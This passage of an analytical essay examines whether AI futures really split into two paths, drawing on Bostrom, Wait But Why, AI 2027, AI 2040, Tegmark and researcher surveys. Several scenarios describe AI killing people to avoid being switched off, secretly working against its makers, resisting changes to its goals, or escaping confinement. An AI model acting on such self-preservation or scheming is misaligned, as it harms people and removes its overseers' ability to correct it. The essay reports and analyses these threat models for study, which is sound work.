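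Just before that, Hawking had listed several dangers: autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, great disruption to the economy, and an AI whose will conflicts with ours. Only the last is an obvious candidate for the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The others could easily occur alongside the end of disease and poverty, which he also hoped for. Neither his summary nor the headline of the University of Cambridge's report on the speech, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016), allowed for such a mixture.

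The picture of two paths suited the occasion, because Hawking was there to open a center for research on steering AI. If AI could turn out either way and nobody knows which, such research is obviously worth funding. Hawking did not need to estimate how likely each path was, or how likely an outcome between them was.

### Bostrom's argument and Urban's balance beam

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave reasons for expecting extreme outcomes, and many people know them from Urban's blog, Wait But Why. In Urban's summary, Bostrom thinks that a machine at the human level would most likely improve itself to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. If it got there even a few days before its nearest rival, it could suppress all competitors permanently. Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", and a machine that uses it to rule the world a "singleton". He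 also argues that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a superintelligent machine need not have a goal that people would find sensible. The future would depend on the singleton's goal, and its makers would have no second attempt if they got that goal wrong.

Urban turned this into a picture of a balance beam. Every species wobbles along the beam, and 99.9% of them have fallen off one side into extinction. On the other side is what he calls species immortality, or permanent safety from extinction. He expects superintelligence to knock humanity off one side or the other. Following Bostrom, he calls both sides "attractor states" (also known as absorbing states), which no species leaves once it enters. Extinction clearly fits this description, but no species has ever reached the other side, so nobody has seen whether one could return from it.

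Urban illustrates the bad side with a story about Turry, a machine that a small company has programmed to write as many handwritten notes as possible and to keep improving. The staff connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later it kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because their atoms are useful, and then covers the Earth with stacks of notes thanking the company's customers. Turry keeps the same goal throughout and becomes far better at pursuing it, without ever turning evil.

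Urban relies on the inventor Ray Kurzweil for the good path. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and a transformed world by 2045, with tiny robots in the blood that repair the body and eventually no death from aging. Urban was surprised that most of the experts who disagreed with Kurzweil still said all this could happen if people reached superintelligence safely, which they considered the hard part. So Kurzweil's followers and the people most afraid of AI could share one picture of the future while disagreeing about which path was more likely.

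### From survey dates to the beam

Urban introduces the beam before he cites any survey. He then asks when superintelligence will arrive and which side of the beam humanity will land on, and uses survey results to answer both questions.

He gets his date of 2060 by adding twenty years of his own to Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 for human-level AI. He also cites a poll by the writer James Barrat at an annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of those who answered, 42% expected AGI by 2030, another 25% by 2050 and another 20% by 2100, while 10% expected it later and 2% never. As with the other conference polls, the attendees had an unusual interest in the goal.

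For the direction, Urban uses Müller and Bostrom's question about outcomes. The mean answers were 52% for a good or extremely good effect, 31% for a bad or extremely bad effect, and 17% for a neutral effect. He concludes that experts are "pretty sure this will be a huge deal".

But "on balance good" and "on balance bad" describe much milder outcomes than immortality and extinction. The four groups in that survey put between 28% and 52% of their probability on the two extremes, so three of the four put most of it on outcomes that aren't on either side of Urban's beam. They were also judging human-level machines rather than superintelligence. Urban points this out and imagines that the neutral share would be even lower for superintelligence, which may be right but is his guess rather than a survey result.

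The essay therefore takes its dates from a survey and its picture of two paths from Bostrom's argument. Readers who see them together can easily think that the surveyed experts endorsed both.

The middle outcome also gradually disappears within the essay. Early on, Urban says that superintelligence could be great, terrible "or something in between". Later he draws a map of expert opinion on which the people in the middle find both extremes plausible and don't know which will happen. People who expect a neutral outcome get a separate camp. Urban puts more than three quarters of the experts he came across into two camps, one confident of a good outcome and the other anxious about a bad one, though he bases this count on his own reading rather than a sample. By the end, he describes humanity as heading for either "a blissful retirement" or "the gallows".

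### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Ten years later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told the story month by month and let the reader pick the ending. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is the writer who scored the AI Impacts milestones. They and three co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

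In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By autumn 2027 its researchers have inconclusive evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. At that point the reader chooses an ending.

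In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and humanity is wiped out. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers cut the links between the copies of Agent-4, question older copies separately, catch them in contradictions, and shut the system down. They replace it with less capable models whose reasoning people can read, and in 2028 they reach a superintelligence that obeys its makers. Poverty and many diseases disappear, and people begin to settle the solar system.

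The slowdown ending is only partly happy, because the committee controls the machines that control everything else. It might return that power to elected institutions or keep it forever, and *AI 2027* treats both as plausible. The two endings therefore include at least three outcomes: extinction, permanent rule by a few people, and a democracy with superintelligent machines. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, a Hungarian report, calls both endings grim, and Alexander has since summed them up as "oligarchy or extinction".

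Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, as what seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for a more hopeful route from the same starting point. In a footnote, they explain that the second ending was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation, and that it takes luck and makes optimistic technical assumptions. The page presents the endings side by side, which makes them look equally likely. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and says that the other contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

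Kokotajlo and his co-authors insist that they were making a forecast, not a recommendation, although they think slowing down is the better choice. In November 2025 they added a note about the date in the title, saying that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but that their median dates were somewhat later.

### From forecasting to planning

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. For them, the two paths split when people decide whether to build it, not after it is built.

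Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project also turned to the decision in *AI 2040*, published on July 9, 2026. *AI 2040* describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world is on track for a "really scary status quo".

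In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes the scenario's plan step by step. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them into data centers that each side can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on how capable AI may become. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is roughly as capable as the best human minds, and use it to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

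The plan doesn't go as slowly as possible, and Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why a very long delay would also be dangerous. The agreement could collapse, since the START arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted only a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Someone could secretly train a dangerous system on the missing 1.5% of the chips. Hardware also keeps improving, so a project that now needs a city-sized data center may one day fit in a university laboratory, where inspectors would never find it. The scenario therefore presents speed as a scale with disaster possible at both ends, whereas *AI 2027* offered a choice between racing and slowing down.

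Getting anyone to slow down may be the harder problem. Kokotajlo recalls asking an audience of about a hundred people, around 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research. According to Qubit, the typical answer was three months, and people thought the company would give up only about a third of that lead for safety. A show of hands is weak evidence, but it suggests few people in the room expected one company to take the slower path on its own.

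The good path has also become harder to describe. Rudolf and Florence argue that as AI has come closer, visions of its benefits have shrunk, partly because people who see a very high risk of extinction concentrate on preventing it. Alexander similarly complains in his post that people can't even picture what it would look like for AI to go well. *AI 2040* tries to fill that gap with details such as a yearly payment to every citizen and a cure for cancer by 2035.

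### Three meanings of "two paths"

"Two paths" can mean two end states, such as extinction and immortality. It can mean two choices open to society, such as racing and slowing down. Or it can mean two rival forecasts, of which at most one will come true.

The *New Yorker* article "Two Paths for A.I." (2025), by Joshua Rothman, mainly contrasts the forecast in *AI 2027* with the one in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect humanity to fall off Urban's beam, so their forecast doesn't correspond to its good side.

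| Text | The two paths | What kind of paths they are |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | a docile machine that makes further invention unnecessary; the alternative is left blank | end states |
| Hawking, 2014 and 2016 | the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity | end states |
| Bostrom, 2014 | a superintelligence with a good goal or with a fatal one | end states |
| Wait But Why, 2015 | immortality or extinction | end states |
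| *AI 2027*, 2025 | slow down or race | choices |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | don't build superintelligence, or build it | choices |
| "Two Paths for A.I.", 2025 | an intelligence explosion or a normal technology | rival forecasts |
| *AI 2040*, 2026 | a negotiated slowdown or the current course | choices |

Some of these labels are debatable. Kokotajlo and his co-authors would call *AI 2027* a forecast, but its two endings depend on how a vote goes, so the reader is comparing two decisions.

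Writers often switch between meanings of the two paths without noticing. The easiest mistake is to treat the choices as end states, so that "slow down" comes to mean survival and "race" comes to mean extinction. Either choice can lead to either end state, but with different odds. Qubit reports that members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI with the wrong goals wipes out humanity at between 10% and 30%. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 30% if companies race and 10% if they slow down. Slowing down is then clearly better, because it cuts the risk by 20 percentage points, but humanity would still have a 70% chance of surviving a race and a 10% chance of going extinct after a slowdown.

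Audiences may also wrongly infer an end state from a forecast. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology may look like an optimist betting on utopia, even if they expect plenty of job losses, fraud and bad policy. Behrens, Alfour and Miotti put such people in a separate category in their taxonomy of expert views, which has three doctrines. Under one, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Under another, humanity will probably lose control of such AI and die out or lose all influence. Under the third, machines will replace much human labor without transforming or ending civilization.

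Alexander's post on *AI 2040* moves between all three meanings. He begins with the end states he fears, the end of the world or permanent rule by a technological elite, and presents the plan as the way to avoid both. Near the end he concedes that he is "wrong about everything" if AI is only going to produce a few modest innovations in the 2040s. The case for the plan depends on rejecting this rival forecast, because anyone who accepts it has no reason to choose between the other paths.

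Not following the plan would not necessarily lead to disaster either. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce, Kokotajlo also discusses the alternatives he considers most likely, and some of them are good.

Even people who want a more varied picture still split things in two. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes five scenarios, which differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Each scenario then divides into two paths, giving ten endings.

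### How audiences respond

Urban thought most people were ignoring the subject. He blamed films for making the danger look silly, and said people struggle to believe in things they haven't seen and are preoccupied with everyday concerns. He wanted to move his readers from indifference into one of the expert camps.

Critics of this kind of writing worry instead that stories about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects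 on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various risks concerned them.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. So reading about extinction doesn't seem to reduce people's other worries, at least in the short run.

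This answers only part of the critics' objection. People can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited space, parliaments limited time, and foundations limited money, so stories about extinction could still crowd out other problems in all three. An experiment in which people read a few headlines and fill in a questionnaire can't measure that effect.

The experiments also tested warnings and promises separately, while the two-path picture combines them. Hope might cancel out the fear, or the contrast might make the subject seem more important than either message would alone. Researchers could test this by giving some participants both endings of a story like *AI 2027*, some only one ending, and others a forecast in which AI changes the world gradually. The comparison with the gradual forecast would matter most, because it would show whether presenting two paths leads people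 to regard middling outcomes as unlikely.

The effect of telling people what experts believe would be harder to test fairly, because it would depend heavily on which result they heard. AI Impacts found in 2023 that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and in 2024 that about half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Both findings summarize expert opinion accurately, but the first would probably reassure people and the second alarm them.

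Readers who seek out these texts don't represent the public well. Neither did the audience at the Harvard event, who rated the risk far higher than most researchers do before anyone had spoken. Some readers don't accept the paths described. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement praised *AI 2040* for its detail but asked why the American government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, which the commenter thought would appeal to voters.

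The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison provides better evidence about the general public. It found that 56% of experts but only 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, most of whom it found through AI conference programs. The other 83% of adults included people who expected the good and bad effects to be about equal and people who weren't sure, as well as those who expected a negative effect. Pew also found that 51% of the adults and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

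The public is evidently less indifferent than Urban supposed in 2015, and much gloomier than the people who build AI. But Pew asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years, so the results don't show that Americans have accepted the two-path picture or that experts have rejected it. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction can answer "positive" if she expects a good outcome otherwise, and someone who expects AI to take his job can answer "negative" without having thought about extinction.

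## Do the possible outcomes really fall into two groups?

Part of the argument for the two-path picture is about very long periods, so the picture could still be right even though researchers in 2023 gave most of their probability to middling outcomes. A middling outcome may be likely for the next few centuries and still eventually give way to an extreme one.

### Why the middle might not last

Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *The Future of Humanity*, although he starts with four families of futures rather than two. In the first, humanity dies out. In the second, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. In the third, technology levels off near today's level or somewhat above it. In the fourth, which he calls posthumanity, technology or wealth radically changes the human condition, for example by letting people live far longer.

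Bostrom then considers how each family fares over tens of thousands of years. Extinction is permanent, so its total probability can only grow with time. A cycle of collapse and recovery is much less stable. Each round carries some chance of extinction and some chance of a breakthrough to a higher level, so the cycle must eventually end unless those chances shrink quickly. A plateau has a similar weakness, though he thinks it could last longer. Given enough time, both the cycle and the plateau therefore end in extinction or a breakthrough.

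Extinction is an absorbing state, meaning that humanity could never leave it. It is harder to show that lasting safety is one too. Bostrom mentions three reasons to expect it. A civilization that survived the arrival of superintelligence would have superintelligent planning to protect it. People living around many stars would be hard to wipe out all at once. And by the time most dangerous technologies had been invented, any that was going to destroy humanity would probably have done so. These reasons suggest that the risk would become very low, but not that it would reach zero. Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilization might fall back to a human condition.

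### A simple model of the fork

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the argument works. In every century, humanity has a 2% chance of going extinct and a 3% chance of reaching lasting safety. Otherwise it carries on as before and faces the same odds in the next century. Extinction can come in the first century, or in the second if nothing happened in the first, and so on, so its eventual probability is

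0.02 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.02 / 0.05 = 40%

If *p* is the chance of extinction per century and *q* is the chance of lasting safety, the eventual shares are

extinction: p / (p + q) = 40%

lasting safety: q / (p + q) = 60%

In the long run, the probability of remaining between the two extremes falls to zero, even though humanity spends most of the early centuries there. The chance that neither extreme has happened is still 60% after a thousand years but below 1% after ten thousand.

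The shares depend only on the ratio between the two chances. If superintelligence made both ten times as large, at 20% and 30% per century, the shares would still be 40% and 60%, but humanity would have an even chance of reaching one of the extremes within the first hundred years. The absorbing-state argument therefore doesn't show when humanity will reach one of them, and anyone who thinks AI will bring this about in our lifetimes needs a separate argument.

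Now add a third lasting state, such as permanent rule by a few people, with a chance of 5% per century. The chances add up to 10%, and the shares become

extinction: 2 / 10 = 20%

lasting safety: 3 / 10 = 30%

permanent rule by a few: 5 / 10 = 50%

Extinction is no less likely than before in any century that humanity reaches in its original condition. But only half as many futures eventually end in extinction, because half of all futures now come under permanent rule first. The two-path picture therefore depends on there being no other lasting state, and showing that extinction is permanent doesn't establish this.

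One could count the third state as bad, which leaves two outcomes, 70% bad and 30% good. One could also count it as survival, since permanent rulers might protect their subjects from extinction forever, which gives 80% survival and 20% extinction. Both groupings are correct, but the first sorts futures by how good they are and the second by whether anyone is left. Urban's balance beam sorts them by survival, and readers naturally assume the immortal side is the good one.

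The model also assumes that the chances stay the same from century to century. If the combined 5% halved every century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never reaching either extreme. Bostrom's condition that the chances must not shrink too fast covers this case. They might shrink if people slowly got better at preventing disasters without ever making themselves completely safe.

### A superintelligence that decides everything

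The argument specific to AI is meant to explain why the fork would come soon. Bostrom's version needs three premises: a superintelligence would have enough power to overrule everyone else, it would gain this power in one decisive transition, and there would be little room for correction afterwards.

Part of the case for the third premise is that a machine with a goal usually has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it, because a later version with other goals would do less to achieve the original one. Software is also well suited to staying the same. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, notes that digital agents could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check themselves against the originals. Human dynasties can't do any of this, which is one reason they change and fall.

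If all three premises hold, the goals of the first superintelligence would determine nearly everything that followed. But those goals could be anything from excellent to terrible. The outcomes would fall into two groups only if slightly wrong goals led to results nearly as bad as completely wrong ones. A machine that shared all human values except the love of variety might give everyone the same perfect afternoon again and again, which many people would call a disaster. It's less clear that *every* small error would be so harmful. A machine that valued music a little less than people do might produce a world that most of them would be delighted with.

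Survey evidence on these premises is thin. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. That trait is important to one prominent argument for expecting extinction from AI. But people could also freely give a system great power, and superintelligence may not exist by 2043.

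The premise about correction has drawn the most direct criticism. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema*, argue that AI depends on people to mine metals, build power plants and chip factories, and lay cables. A superintelligence would presumably know this and try to keep humanity alive. It could do without people only if machines took over all of this work, and each major step toward that would be a "natural checkpoint" where people could intervene. Robots have also improved far more slowly than software. The researchers accept that an AI might manipulate people into doing the physical work, and they recommend the same kind of training and tools that protect people from fraud today.

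In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) calls a similar objection the best one the skeptics have. The objection is that people usually allow innovation and fix problems as they come up. This approach was slow for asbestos and leaded petrol, but it has worked for thousands of other inventions, and Nielsen expects it to work for AI in the short term. He doubts it will work over a longer period, because it requires capabilities to grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. He gives the example of Admiral Leahy, who, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

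Checkpoints also help only if somebody is willing to stop at them. A government may see an automated chip factory as a risk, but also as a source of jobs, tax revenue and advantage over a rival. *Noema*'s essayists weaken the picture of a machine that takes over within days by showing that there would probably be time to intervene, but they don't show that people would use that time.

Nielsen's main concern also casts doubt on the good path. He thinks the danger lies in the power of superintelligence itself, even if every machine does what its makers want. He suggests there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus. Superintelligent machines could find it sooner, and somebody could remove the safeguards that stop them from sharing it. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it took only a few hundred dollars to make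 an existing open model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents. If Nielsen is right, giving the first superintelligence good goals would not bring lasting safety unless it also stopped everyone else from building dangerous ones.

### Losing control slowly

Two-path accounts leave out some outcomes that have no decisive transition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of control in which no machine seizes power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does all of these jobs better, that need disappears, and so does much of the pressure to treat people well. Each step can look sensible, since a company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A state that taxes machines also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Eventually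 people may lose all their influence and have no way to get it back.

This directly challenges the idea of checkpoints, because people pass each one voluntarily, but it is a weaker challenge to the fork. Kulveit and colleagues regard the end result as an existential catastrophe, so a defender of the two-path picture can accept everything they say and treat their scenario as a slower route to the bad outcome. It does change the advice, because a perfectly obedient AI would prevent a machine from taking over but would do little to stop competition from pushing people out.

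The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes a different slow route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts "decisive" risks, where a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, where many smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption wear down a society's ability to cope until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. The institutions themselves fail in this account, whereas Kulveit describes people losing influence over institutions that may keep running very well.

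Bostrom's essay contains a reply to the second account, although he wrote the essay long before she wrote hers. If civilization collapses and people survive, he finds it hard to think of a plausible reason why they could never rebuild. He therefore treats a global collapse short of extinction as a recoverable setback for humanity as a whole. On that view, accumulating harms either end in extinction or return humanity to the middle, where it faces the fork again later. The reply works for a history that spans a hundred thousand years, but it would be little comfort to anyone who lived through the collapse or to a government deciding what to prevent.

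### Obedient machines and permanent rulers

A superintelligence could decide the future without having goals of its own. Wait But Why repeats Bostrom's distinction between an oracle, which answers questions, a genie, which carries out one command at a time, and a sovereign, which pursues a broad goal as it sees fit. With an oracle or a genie, the goals that matter are those of whoever uses it. If only a few people can use it, solving the problem of control could leave them in charge of everyone else for good. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* leaves this possibility open.

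Bostrom saw early on that such a regime might last. He says a plateau could last partly because a very stable political system, with much greater powers of surveillance, might choose to keep things as they are. AI would remove some of the usual ways tyrannies end. Rulers would not need soldiers who might refuse to shoot, or officials who might leak their plans, and machines could go on enforcing the rules after the rulers had died. *Beyond Existential Risk* judges that humanity is at least as likely to enter some lasting state of this general kind this century, in its values, institutions or distribution of power, as it is to go extinct.

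People usually fit a permanent global tyranny into the two paths by defining it as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition covers anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, which would include such a tyranny. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that one all-powerful ruler could produce almost any kind of society. A cruel ruler might create something worse than extinction, while a kind one might cure diseases, leave people mostly alone and refuse only to hold elections. Grouping both with human extinction tells us very little about what life would be like.

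There is an argument that even selfish rulers would end up doing good. People soon run out of useful ways to spend money on themselves, whereas they can always do more for a good cause. Take a ruler whose satisfaction is

U = ln(x) + 0.001 × y

where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on good causes. She cares about herself far more, at first. But each extra unit spent on herself adds only 1/x, so once she has spent 1,000 units it adds no more than a good cause would. With a fortune of 10,000 units she gives away 90%, and with ten million she gives away 99.99%. If nearly everyone has at least a weak wish to do good, immense wealth would turn most rulers into benefactors.

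The paper gives two reasons to doubt that the outcomes fall into two groups. First, some selfish wishes have no natural limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. Second, a ruler who spends nearly everything on what she believes to be good may be wrong about it, and might fill the universe with temples to her god. She could also avoid hearing any argument that might change her mind.

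Spreading the machines more widely would make permanent rule less likely, but it would make Nielsen's problem worse, because a recipe for ruin is most dangerous when many people can look for it. This tradeoff suggests that a policy can't simply move the world toward one good outcome and away from one bad one.

### AI that spreads slowly, arrives late or never comes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, and they reject the idea of a decisive transition. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that hospitals, courts and factories have to change how they work before they can use a new system, and that this change is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. That leaves time to notice problems and make rules. The result, in their view, is a long series of gains and losses rather than utopia or catastrophe.

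Someone can accept this account of the next few decades and still believe in a fork later on. Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence exists, and says it might be many decades away without changing his basic concerns. Bostrom asks people who doubt radical technologies whether they mean that these are impossible or only that they will take a long time, such as 200 or 10,000 years. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which period matters. But a slow arrival also changes the odds, because people who have fifty years to see how each new kind of system behaves have far more opportunities to correct it than people who have two. Defenders of the fork who say it will only take longer are therefore giving up some of the third premise.

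Superintelligence might also never arrive, because people decide not to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to hold off until someone knows how to build it safely. Bostrom considers a lasting ban on technological development beyond a certain point, and finds several obstacles. Enough people would have to want the ban despite what they might gain from the technology. No country or underground group could be allowed to continue development. The ban would have to hold for tens of thousands of years. If a government enforced it with worldwide surveillance or by changing what people want, that might transform the human condition as much as the forbidden technology would have.

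These are good reasons to doubt that "never" is a stable state, but they count much less against a delay. If the world postponed superintelligence by two hundred years, everyone alive today would live out their lives between the two outcomes. A delay could also change where humanity ends up. In the two-outcome model, if the extra research lowered the chance of extinction from 2% to 1% per century and raised the chance of lasting safety from 3% to 4%, the eventual chance of extinction would fall from 40% to 20%, and that of lasting safety would rise from 60% to 80%.

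### Survival with most of the value lost

The most abstract challenge concerns the good outcomes. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures would be very good. Humanity could survive, become rich and avoid every obvious disaster, yet still achieve only a small part of what it could have. It might, for example, mistreat huge numbers of digital minds because nobody recognized that they could suffer. People in the past thought they lived in decent societies while keeping slaves, and a future society could make an equally serious mistake.

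Whether this undermines the two-path picture depends on how one measures value. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "Dichotomy" for the claim that nearly all likely futures fall into one cluster with little or no value and another with very high value. Bostrom made the idea of existential risk depend partly on a similar claim, writing that the concept is most useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories" and less useful if they form a continuous range. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines three arguments for Dichotomy.

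The first argument is that any civilization that is good enough will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested this. The argument assumes that people who discover what is right will do it. The paper argues that they might not care, or that earlier decisions might prevent them from acting on it.

The second argument is that there is a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilizations would come close to it. The paper's example is a hundred billion people living freely and happily, at peace, on an unspoiled Earth. Hardly anyone would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, so it must already be near the limit. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then range from slightly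 bad to unimaginably bad, and they would no longer form two clusters.

The third argument, by contrast, supports a division into two groups. If the best use of resources is thousands of times better than ordinary ones, then any future that misses it is worth almost nothing by comparison. But the peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people would then probably belong in the low group with extinction, which isn't what readers imagine when told that AI will lead to either a wonderful future or a terrible one. The paper takes no position on whether the best uses really are so much better.

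Even if they are, different groups may control different parts of the future. If those who aim for the best use of resources hold 30% of them and everyone else produces little of value, the total comes to about 30% of what was possible, which is an intermediate outcome. The paper regards this as a strong general reason to doubt Dichotomy. Uncertainty is another reason. Suppose you give a 50% chance that all futures are worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance that their values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The even spread puts 80% of its probability between 10 and 90, so overall you should put 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% there. The paper adds that this reasoning is too quick if far more is at stake in the first case, but it finds no convincing reason to think so.

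These questions can change what people ought to do. Someone who accepts the fork will try above all to raise the chance of landing on the good side. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests that rule with a world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from terrorism from 1% to zero, but would make all of the future 5% worse through authoritarian control. If the future without it would be worth 100, the expected values are

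without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

with the world government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

Someone following the rule would choose the government, although the world would be better without it. The numbers in this example are also invented, so we can't draw conclusions about real institutions from it. But it shows that a person who divides futures into only two groups can overlook a large loss within one of them.

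### Twelve scenarios instead of two

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the article containing Hawking's "best or worst thing" remark, later described twelve possible aftermaths of the race to superintelligence in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He offers them for readers to compare and does not claim that they are equally likely or that the list is complete.

Humanity goes extinct in three of the twelve scenarios. In "conquerors", machines get rid of people. In "self-destruction", people drive themselves extinct before anyone builds a superintelligence. In "descendants", machines gradually replace people, who view them with pride, as parents might view gifted children. Some readers would call the last a good outcome, even though it lies on the extinct side of Urban's beam.

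Among the scenarios with survivors, "zookeeper" is clearly grim, because a superintelligence keeps some people much as people keep animals. Under a "benevolent dictator", a machine runs society by strict rules, and most people are content. In "enslaved god", people confine a superintelligence and use it for good or ill, depending on who controls it. Two other scenarios avoid superintelligence. In "1984", a surveillance state suppresses the research, and in "reversion", people choose to return to a simpler way of life.

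Readers will disagree about which of these twelve outcomes are good, because the answer depends on what they want. A person who cares most about freedom might prefer reversion to the benevolent dictator, while someone with a sick child might prefer the dictator. This is the main difference from the two-path picture, where everyone can agree on which path to take.

A defender of the two-path picture could reply that several of Tegmark's scenarios would not last. Somebody in the simpler society would eventually reinvent computers, and an imprisoned superintelligence might escape. That may be true, but the defender has to argue it separately for each scenario, and the argument is weakest where a machine enforces the arrangement.

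### What researchers worry about most

AI researchers' own worries mostly concern things that belong on neither path. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 of them eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These are the five that the most respondents thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Share with substantial or extreme concern |
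|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

When Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came only seventh. Two scenarios close to gradual disempowerment ranked even lower. In one, automation leaves most people economically powerless, and in the other, AI with the wrong goals reduces humans' role in making decisions. Still, more than 30% of respondents thought each of the eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern.

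In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, using an open question to ask what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, according to the team's report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The team had expected researchers to think very differently from the public, but found that the two groups largely agreed about which risks mattered most. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not".

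That answer goes too far, because a result of 3% on the open question is compatible with a median of 5% or 10% on the AI Impacts questions. The open question records each person's greatest worry, while the AI Impacts questions measure how likely people think one particular disaster is. Suppose a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and all think that false information is certain to do serious harm. All hundred might name false information as their greatest worry, and none would name extinction, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction would still be 5%.

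The periods also differ. A worry about AI may concern this year's elections. The concern question covered thirty years, and two of the three AI Impacts questions about extinction set no deadline. "Concern" is also ambiguous. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario may be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and their results can't distinguish between these reasons.

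Differences in the samples may also explain some of the contrast. AI Impacts says that O'Donovan's team wasn't transparent about how it chose which researchers to survey, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is a rival, so its criticism isn't neutral. But O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4%, so its 3% figure needs at least as much caution as AI Impacts' own results.

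The two findings don't contradict each other, but there is still some tension between them. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths. The AI Impacts questions also cover permanent disempowerment, but even if extinction accounted for only a tenth of that 5%, the expected toll would be 40 million. Someone who believed this and weighed risks by their size would probably name it as their greatest worry, or at least seriously consider doing so.

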